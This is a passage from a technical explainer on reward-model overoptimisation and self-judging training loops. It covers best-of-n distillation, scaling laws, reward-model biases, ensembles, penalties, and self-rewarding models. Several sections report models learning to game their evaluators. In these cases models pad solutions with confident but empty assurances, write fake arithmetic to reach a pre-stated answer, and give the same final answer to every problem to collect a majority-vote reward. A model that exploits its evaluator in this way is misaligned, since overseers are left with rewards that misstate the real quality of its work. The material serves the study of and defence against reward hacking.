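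The practical version, J-BOND, uses best-of-2. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the policy and two from a reference model called the anchor. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers, and its own answer is penalized if it scores below both. After every training step, the anchor's weights move slightly towards the policy's, for example by 2% of the difference. The policy is therefore learning to match the best of two answers from a slightly older version of itself, so the selection compounds as it does over repeated rounds.

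In the summarisation experiment, BOND with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped gaining reward, while the version with a moving anchor kept gaining. The smallest n stopped first. Sessa and colleagues present the moving anchor as an advantage because developers don't have to choose n in advance, but they warn that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimisation. A loop that keeps increasing its effective n will reach that point unless something stops it.

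A run that stops in time can still produce a good model. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1, whose 7-billion-parameter version outperformed a comparable Mistral model on safety and instruction following.

### A game with the reward model as referee

Yang and colleagues describe the repeated loop as a game between two policies. Both players answer the same prompt, and the answer with the higher reward-model score wins. Each player tries to maximise the average logarithm of its answer's chance of at least tying with the opponent's. Repeated best-of-n converges to a policy that is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning neither player could do better by changing its policy alone.

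The logarithm makes the game hard to optimise, so the WIND ("win rate dominance") method uses the plain win rate instead. It searches directly for the kind of unbeatable policy that unrestrained, repeated best-of-n reaches. In the experiments, WIND matched or outperformed J-BOND and used samples more efficiently.

The method resembles self-play in Go, except that the reward model determines the winner instead of the rules of the game. A policy that prefers a bad move would lose games in Go, but it wins here if the reward model overrates that move. In the earlier two-move example, the equilibrium policy always plays B, the overrated move, and a faster algorithm reaches that mistake sooner.

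### How far selection moves the policy

The formula given earlier for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of best-of-n assumes that no two answers have the same score and that each answer is extremely unlikely on its own. Take an answer that scores higher than a share $u$ of the policy's answers. Best-of-n produces it $n u^{n-1}$ times as often as the policy does. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers. For winners, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

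$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this gives 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It becomes exact as every answer's probability approaches zero. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With 16 samples and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats.

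The formula fails badly when there are few possible answers. If a policy gives two answers with equal probability, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, but the true divergence is only 0.69 nats and never exceeds that, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. The approximation can also become less accurate over repeated rounds. Three rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to best-of-4,096, and with the same $\delta$ the formula could then be wrong by more than its own value. Long answers usually have probabilities far below one in a million, but short ones often don't.

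The divergence also adds up across steps when search uses a reward model to select each step of a solution. Choosing the best of 4 samples at each of ten steps can move the policy by up to 6.4 nats, about as far as choosing the best of 1,600 whole answers. Selecting by step therefore gives search many more chances to find errors in the reward model for the same amount of sampling. But a single step may be easier to judge than a whole solution, so this arithmetic doesn't show that step-level reward models are easier to exploit overall.

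### True quality rises, then falls

The divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not whether it has improved. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured both for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then used best-of-n to select answers by proxy score, and measured the true reward with the gold model.

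As $n$ increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The first coefficient, $\alpha$, is the initial gain in true reward per unit of distance. It is lower than the corresponding slope for the proxy score, and the paper attributes the difference to selection for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. The second coefficient, $\beta$, sets how quickly further movement turns the gain into a loss. The researchers think it mostly reflects answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, as in the earlier example of answer length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift towards answers that the evaluator has rarely seen.

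True reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. The researchers chose this curve from results with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted a run with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, as one would expect if they made fewer exploitable errors. By contrast, increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which true reward peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

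Plain best-of-n rarely gets far past the peak because the compute needed for each answer grows with $n$. Distillation removes that limit. The table applies the curve to repeated best-of-16, assuming exact distillation and illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
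| 3 | 4,096 | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3.18 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 17 million | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 5.17 | −0.18 |

Most of the gain comes in the first two rounds, and after ten rounds the policy is worse than when it started. The fourth round is slightly beyond the largest $n$ in the experiment, so the values in the last two rows are long extrapolations.

The gold model is also a simplification. Real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs, and this experiment leaves out that source of error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the set-up in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. It fits the effect of more training data with the function $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This function grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so more data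 of the same kind brings slow progress.

### What strong reward models still get wrong

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models for known systematic errors. Four were near the top of a standard ranking, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The test for length bias paired an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem with either a concise correct solution or a padded version nearly three times as long. The older model preferred long answers, but several newer ones were more likely to choose the incorrect solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

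| Bias | Finding | Did a simple correction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Yes |
| Confidence | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty | Yes |
| Position | Preferences varied by 2 to 28% with an answer's place in a list | For three of the five models |
| Agreement with the user | Models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases | No |
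| Writing style | Rewards varied weakly with how closely an answer matched a particular language model's style | No |

The agreement figures include only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. In those cases, the user's suggestion overrode a judgement that the model could otherwise make correctly.

Any of these errors can change which answer best-of-n selects. If one candidate agrees with a mistaken user and another corrects the mistake, the reward model may score the first higher, and the policy will then train on it.

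The simple correction compares the model's internal activations for two sets of examples, such as long and short correct answers. The average difference gives a direction associated with length, and the correction removes the component along that direction before the model computes its score. In best-of-64 on new mathematics questions, this almost eliminated the link between reward and length, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Unlike the remedies below, this method changes the evaluator itself. It also adds some outside information about correctness, because the examples for length come from questions with known answers.

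### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same answer. Coste and colleagues trained five small proxy reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and used a larger gold model to measure true reward. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the training labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

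Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from their average, prevented any visible fall in gold reward, with or without the reversed labels. With reversed labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average result from a single proxy. The plain average failed in that case. One proxy that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average enough for that answer to win.

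This is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors specific to one model, but randomly reversed labels are an easy test because they don't teach all five models the same false rule. Real preference data may teach them one. All five models studied by Fein and colleagues preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one, although they came from three developers and had different base models. An ensemble of them would probably do the same. It might do better on length, where the older and newer models err in opposite directions.

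An ensemble of evaluators makes the policy more cautious when its members disagree. It doesn't correct the members that were wrong, and an answer that every member overrates still wins in every later round.

### Penalties and early stopping

A penalty for leaving the reference policy works even when every reward model makes the same mistake, because it doesn't depend on detecting the mistake. Training maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy is then

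$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$. In the two-move example, the policy starts by choosing B 20% of the time, and the evaluator scores B at 0.8 and A at 0.6. Without a penalty, the policy would end up choosing B every time and winning 30% of its games.

| Penalty weight λ | Final share of B | True win rate |
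|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 32% |

The win rate was 54% before training, so every penalty in the table reduces the damage without preventing it. The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. If B's score of 0.8 had been accurate, a penalty weight of 1 would have blocked nearly all of a real improvement.

The choice of reference matters in a repeated loop. Yang and colleagues' version, which mixes in the original policy every round, has a fixed limit. J-BOND's extra penalty applies to distance from the moving anchor, so it slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it can go. In the Gemma experiments, divergence from the original policy rose steadily during training.

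Even a fixed reference may not usefully limit the policy if rewards can grow indefinitely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. If each answer appears in only one pair, DPO can keep increasing the implied reward gap between the two answers without limit. The penalty for departing from the reference then affects how fast the policy reaches a degenerate solution, but not which solution it reaches. The resulting policy avoids the rejected answers but may also give almost no probability to the preferred ones. The paper's alternative trains the policy to match explicit reward models and optimises for the worst case among several of them. It outperformed DPO when the preference data were biased, though it relies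 on at least one of the reward models being reasonable.

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty combined with a cautious ensemble prevented overoptimisation without a noticeable loss of performance. Without the ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimisation, and it significantly reduced the final gold reward.

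The reward model can't signal when to stop training early, because its score is still rising when true quality peaks. ReST continues an Improve step for as long as the reward on held-out sentences improves. This protects against memorising the training sentences, but it doesn't reveal the reward model's errors, because the same model scores the held-out sentences. The fitted curve puts the best stopping point at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, but estimating those coefficients requires gold scores. A developer without outside measurements can only choose a conservative distance in advance.

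Stopping best-of-n distillation also leaves the reward model unchanged. If a developer later resumes with the same reward model, the policy will keep moving towards the same overrated answers. Retraining the reward model on new human labels could reduce its error.

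## What happens when a language model judges its own outputs and trains on the verdicts?

A frozen reward model can't improve, and new human labels are expensive. A self-rewarding language model avoids both problems by using one network to write answers and score them. Each round of training on the preferred answers therefore also changes the evaluator. Without new outside labels, its judgement could get better or worse.

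### One network as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, Meta's open language model, in this way. They began with two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The first contained 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with good answers, and the second contained 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant had human rankings of several answers to the same prompt, but not the reasoning and scores that a judge has to write. The researchers had a fine-tuned model write these and kept the ones whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as the humans had.

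The judging prompt awards an answer up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when using this prompt, but on only 26.6% when using a version that described the five levels as multiple-choice options.

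In each self-judged round, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the model being trained samples four answers to each. The model being trained also scores each answer three times, and the scores are averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair, unless they tie, and DPO makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other. This is best-of-4 distillation, except that the model also learns from the worst answer. Training on the good answers alone didn't help.

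The first of the paper's three iterations used only the seed data. In the second, the model trained on 3,964 pairs that it had labelled itself, and the resulting model labelled 6,942 more for the third.

| | Seed data only | After one self-judged round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs on which the judge agrees with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
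| Answers with a perfect score that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

Yuan and colleagues argue that a model's judging improves along with its writing. A frozen reward model can be no better than the human data it was trained on, but in their method the same network writes and judges, and judging is itself an instruction-following task. As the model gets better at following instructions, it should therefore judge better and produce better labels for the next round. They call this "a kind of virtuous circle", though they expect the improvement to level off in practice.

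The judging figures modestly support this argument. Human-ranked seed data raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-judged rounds added 3.0. The test set contained roughly 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. The test answers also came from people, but in training the judge scores the model's own answers, which had more than doubled in length. Its accuracy on those could have changed differently.

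The rise in win rate has a similar weakness, because GPT-4, like the judge, may favor long answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. But scores on several benchmarks with fixed answers fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to training prompts that had little to do with those tasks.

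The loop also relied on an outside judge to decide when to stop each round. Every 200 steps, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare saved versions of the model on 253 prompts. If the model's own scores had started to reward worse answers, this check might have ended the round before they did much damage.

Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They ran three iterations in a single setting, used another language model for some of the grading, and did not establish whether the model could learn to exploit its own judge.

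### Judging the judgements

In that loop, the judge improved only as a by-product of training the writer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The same network has a third role, as a meta-judge that compares two judgements of one answer and picks the more accurate one. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller and newer model, and ran for four rounds. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge compared the judgements of the answer whose scores varied most. The best and worst of those judgements became a training pair for the judge.

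The researchers also had to stop answers from growing longer, because the judge favoured length. They chose the shortest of the answers with scores near the top as the preferred answer, and the longest of those near the bottom as the rejected one. If the scores ran from 2.8 to 4.8, for example, the setting in the last round would count every answer above 4.0 as near the top. Without this rule in the fourth round, the average answer had 2,212 characters instead of 2,003. Training cannot change the rule, which corrects an error the researchers already knew about.

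After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%. The judge remained weak. On 170 pairs of answers where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the version without judge training. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error is almost four points. Training on such a judge's verdicts can still help if its errors are mostly random.

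The meta-judge's errors were systematic. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. It also developed a strong preference for the judgement shown first, which it chose in 48% of equal-score pairs before that round and 88% after it. This bias grew even though the researchers had shown the meta-judge each pair in both orders and weighted the results to cancel it.

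The judge's scores showed the same pattern. Its average score for the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The same model wrote the answers each time, so better writing can't explain the increase. Scores this close to the maximum also make it harder to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

The evaluator chose training data with a mild preference for high scores, and training on that data made the preference almost absolute, so the loop entrenched the bias. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. The researchers think this was because the model's own answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. The win rate kept rising in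 rounds three and four, when they trained only the writer.

### When the labels are unreliable

Smaller models have more trouble judging. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, found that models with about 7 billion parameters got worse in the first self-judged round when they scored answers from a judging prompt. The researchers therefore used a reward that needs no written judgement. With $\pi_t$ as the current model and $\pi_0$ as the original, the reward for answer $y$ is

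$$r(y)=\log\pi_t(y)-\log\pi_0(y)$$

An answer scores highly if training has already made it more likely, and DPO then makes it even more likely. The paper proves that alternating between labelling and training converges, but the proof doesn't require the labels to be right. Like Samuel's checkers evaluator, the model can become consistent with itself without becoming accurate.

CREAM, the paper's remedy, estimates how reliable the labels are by having the previous round's model rank the same five answers. If the two models order seven of the ten possible pairs the same way, the consistency rate $C$ for that prompt is 0.7. The method averages this rate over all prompts and uses it to soften the labels. If $m$ is the margin by which DPO favours the preferred answer, the loss for a pair becomes

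$$-C\log\sigma(m)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(m)=C$. With a hard label, $C$ is 1 and training keeps pushing the margin up without limit. With a $C$ of 0.73, it stops at a margin of about 1.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, science, common sense and school mathematics. The external reward model in the comparison also had access to the correct answers for these tasks.

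| Model and source of labels | Seed data only | After one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, self-reward | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama-2, external reward model | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama-3, self-reward | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama-3, external reward model | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Plain self-reward lowered Llama-2's score by more than nine points, mostly in the second round. Llama-3, the stronger model, barely changed. This fits the idea that such a loop amplifies whatever judgement it starts with. CREAM prevented Llama-2's decline, and by the second round it had improved Llama-3 more than external labels had. But Llama-2's gain with CREAM was only about a tenth of its gain with external labels.

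Consistency is only an indirect sign of accuracy. Two successive versions of a model will rank answers of similar quality differently. The labels for those pairs are close to random, so softening them limits the damage. But if both versions overrate the same kind of answer, their rankings match, and the shared error counts as evidence that the labels are reliable. With CREAM on Llama-3, the consistency rate rose from 0.73 to 0.92, so the labels in the second round were barely softened. Yet the models ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly. CREAM also averages the rate over each round, so it doesn't soften the labels of doubtful pairs more than the rest.

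Wang and colleagues also measured consistency against the external reward model instead of the model's previous version. After one round, Llama-2 averaged 50.2 with the external model and 48.8 with its own earlier version, the latter slightly below its starting average. For Llama-3, the two averages were almost equal. Llama-2, which had the poorer judgement, therefore gained more from the external comparison.

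### Drift without any training

A model's ratings can also drift while its weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays. One copy of the model judged the essay, giving feedback and a score out of 10, and another rewrote it. The two copies repeated this five times. Three human annotators graded each version using the same criteria, seeing one essay at a time.

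When GPT-3.5 was the judge, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revision. When the same model graded each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. It could therefore judge the essays' quality reasonably well, and seeing the earlier exchange inflated its scores. People saw the same steady improvement as the judge only in grammar and punctuation.

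The researchers varied how many earlier revisions each copy of the model could see. When the writer and judge both saw one revision, or both saw three, the judge's scores differed clearly from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three. When one copy saw one revision and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the annotators found that its later essays did improve.

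This experiment tested search without distillation. Repeated revision against a judge was enough to produce text that the judge overrated, and a loop that trained on the final essays would have built that error into the policy. Judging each answer in a fresh context is a simple precaution. The self-rewarding experiment already does this, since its judging prompt contains only the instruction and one answer. This precaution can't help with errors that the writer and judge share because they have the same weights.

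### From 30% to over 90%, then collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how long self-judgement keeps helping on GSM8K, where they could check every answer. Their 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes a solution, then rereads the problem and solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". The model samples six solutions per problem, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

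Without seeing a correct answer during training, the model improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, almost exactly matching a run that used the real answers as its reward. The increase probably overstates how much mathematics it learned, because *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% for the same untrained model with a different prompt and a more flexible answer check. Much of the training may have taught the model to present answers in the required form. Self-judgement could still teach this as well as an answer key, which is useful.

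When the researchers kept training, the reward continued to rise while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. In one problem, a customer orders food worth \$15.00 and needs to reach \$18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer 12 before doing any work, wrongly put the order at \$18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The correct answer is 3. The researchers think such solutions exploit a tendency in the evaluator to agree with confident claims.

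Freezing the evaluator made little difference to accuracy in the shorter runs. When the evaluator was a frozen copy of another small model, either SmolLM3 or Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then declined. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the evaluator changing along with the policy. In the self-judging run, the evaluator changed only as a side effect, because the update trained the model to produce solutions, not verdicts.

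The researchers next averaged rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model had found solution templates that most evaluators accepted. The researchers did not test taking the lowest score rather than the average, a method that had worked for Coste and colleagues.

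### The true answer on one prompt in a hundred

Giving the evaluator the correct answer on some prompts prevented accuracy from collapsing. The policy still received only the problem, and the evaluator judged the remaining prompts without the answer. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when the evaluator had correct answers for 10% of prompts, and it declined slightly with 1%.

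Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose the unaided evaluator assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for an honest, correct solution and 0.99 for an empty but confident one. The empty solution then earns about 0.095 more reward than the honest one. If the evaluator can see the true answer, it might lower the empty solution's probability to 0.001, which would put its reward about 6.8 below the honest one's. The policy can't tell which prompts the evaluator will check against a known answer, so its incentive depends on the average reward across all prompts.

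| Prompts with the true answer | Average gain from the empty solution | Average loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095 | 0 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.068 | Slightly |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.680 | No |

These invented numbers illustrate how a rare check can offset a small, frequent advantage. A reward that counted "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0 would penalize each failed check much less.

The 1% result comes from one small model and one benchmark with short numerical answers. Given the slight decline, an even longer run might eventually fail. Checking against a known answer is also a particularly strong test, because comparing two numbers requires almost no judgement.

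Self-judgement can still add something that an answer key lacks. In another experiment, each problem included the correct answer during training and a random one during testing. Models trained on real answers or with the question about correctness learned to justify whatever number they saw. A model trained with a question about whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer solved over 80% of the test problems despite the false hint. Adding a question about length made solutions nearly half as long without a significant loss of accuracy, though here the evaluator received the exact character count.

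Rentschler and Roberts also combined self-judgement with answer checking on reading tasks, where the model judged whether its answers were faithful to the supplied text. Accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness rose from 61.8% with answer checking alone to 70.4% with both. But average accuracy on the training tasks fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and accuracy on DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs, fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. They conclude that self-judgement works best as a complement to verifiable rewards.

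### A judge that doesn't label its own training data

J-Zero, the method from Chu and colleagues, trains its Judge model in every round but doesn't use the Judge's own scores as labels. A Challenger model writes tasks meant to draw poor answers from a Solver model, the Solver learns to score well on them, and the Judge provides the scores. The Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the loop begins with much outside knowledge even though the paper describes the method as using no data.

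The Judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of answer pairs, with the answers in each pair ranked by how the loop produced them. In the first kind, the Solver's answer is ranked above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer well. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is ranked above the Solver's direct answer.

To test these assumptions, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in both orders. In the first kind of pair, Claude preferred the Solver's answer 87.9% of the time at the start, but this fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. The assembled answer won 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth round, but later won 70 to 80% of the time. So by Claude's standard, only about 55% of the Judge's labels were right in the first round. The early Judge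 apparently withstood the wrong labels because it was already a strong reward model.

The table compares ten-round runs that started with Qwen3-4B-Base as both Challenger and Solver. The first column covers mathematics, general reasoning and instructions that a program can check. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks.

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
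| Frozen Judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge trained in the loop | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The run with a frozen Judge kept pace with the full method for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full method improved through all ten. Training the Judge accounted for less than a fifth of the total gain on checkable tasks and about two-fifths on open-ended ones. The Judge's score on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, also rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of that improvement came on pairs where the worse answer has the more polished style, where its score rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. This is direct evidence that the loop reduced a systematic evaluator error without new human labels.

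The labels aren't fully independent of the Judge, however. The Solver is trained to earn high ratings from the Judge, so if the Judge overrates a flaw, the Solver will learn to produce it. The first kind of pair then labels the flawed answer as better than the Challenger's, which can teach the Judge to overrate the flaw further. The subtask pairs may not correct this, since the Solver also writes the partial answers. The RM-Bench results suggest this effect didn't dominate within ten rounds, but the paper doesn't measure the Judge's errors on the answers the Solver learned to exploit.

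The benefit also varied between models. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the Challenger and Solver, the combined average rose by only 1.1 points, compared with 10.3 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Chu and colleagues tested no Solver larger than 8 billion parameters, and their Judge was always a separate reward model. Their results don't show whether the method would work if one language model filled all three roles, as in the original self-rewarding loop.

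## Can a loop improve with no outside truth at all?

A loop without outside truth can improve a model for a while, because the model's first answer is often not the best it can give. Checking, voting or splitting a question into parts may produce a better answer, and distillation can then teach the model to give that answer directly. In mathematics, such loops have sometimes worked as well as training on correct answers, but most of them later collapsed when training continued on a large set of questions.

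### How a model can improve on its first answer

Checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which may take many attempts, but checking a solution takes one calculation. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 4,000 of these puzzles in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training on answers that a program can check.) The reward in this experiment was instead the model's own verdict on each solution. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, and then partly recovered. The true success rate rose throughout.

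The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-trained version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues class this reward as external because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. But the model does the arithmetic itself, and training can change how it does so, so its verdicts aren't outside truth.

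A majority vote requires no checking. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample from the model is right with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Samples | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

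Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 40% of the time on the rest, and its wrong answers to each question are all the same. Single answers are right 54% of the time and a vote of 25 is right 64% of the time, but no number of samples can raise the average above 70%. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half the votes. For example, a right answer given 40% of the time will usually beat six wrong answers given 10% of the time each.

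Distillation can bring a further gain when the errors in its labels are random. Suppose each label is a score that is typically off by one point, and the student can't tell 100 similar answers apart. It learns roughly the average of their labels, which has a random error of only about 0.1. A student that memorises each label doesn't get this reduction. If every label is also half a point too high, the scores of both students will be too.

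A slow judgement made in several steps can also be better than a fast one. Iterated amplification, a training scheme from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is based on this idea. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The next model learns to give the combined answer directly, and its copies then help with harder questions. Splitting the question has the same role as tree search in AlphaZero. The original scheme relies on the person's judgement, which comes from outside the loop. The loop would have no outside input if the model also split the questions and combined the answers.

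Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 99% of the time. Adding eight numbers takes seven such steps, and all seven are right 93% of the time, which may be much better than guessing the total directly. If the next model matches that accuracy on eight numbers, it can help add 16 numbers with 86% accuracy. After two more doublings, to 64 numbers, accuracy is only 53%. Errors build up unless each distillation averages some of them out. The method also fails if the model splits questions or combines the answers badly. In J-Zero's early rounds, assembled answers usually lost to direct ones.

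### Majority votes as a reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested majority voting in a method they call Self-Rewarded Training. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The votes come from the latest version of the model, so the rewarded answers change as it trains.

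At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on. When the training problems came from MATH or from past years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it matched the peak accuracy of a run that used the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, test accuracy at first rose about as fast as in a run with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of that run's final level and then fell sharply. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to collapse.

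The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is optimal under the reward. All 32 solutions receive the maximum reward if they give the same answer, and the easiest way to guarantee agreement is to ignore the question.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Performance improved briefly, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In the paper's two printed examples, one about a sugar solution and one about a moment of inertia, the reasoning reaches the correct answer (68.4 grams in the first), but the model then writes 0 as its final answer. Because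 every sample gave 0, each matched the majority and earned the full reward.

The model could evidently still solve these two problems. The vote counted only final answers, so nothing rewarded the model for reporting the result of its own reasoning. In these experiments, voting improved only models with extra mathematical training. Rahman and colleagues also tested self-certainty, a reward for next-word probabilities that are far from evenly spread over the vocabulary. Performance with that reward collapsed in every setting.

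### Sharpening the first preference

He and colleagues explain both the gain and the later failure as sharpening, in which training makes a model more confident in what it already prefers. Their derivation starts from the penalised objective used earlier for a frozen reward model, with $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty. The reward is now 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other answer. If the majority answer has probability $p$, full optimisation in one round raises it to

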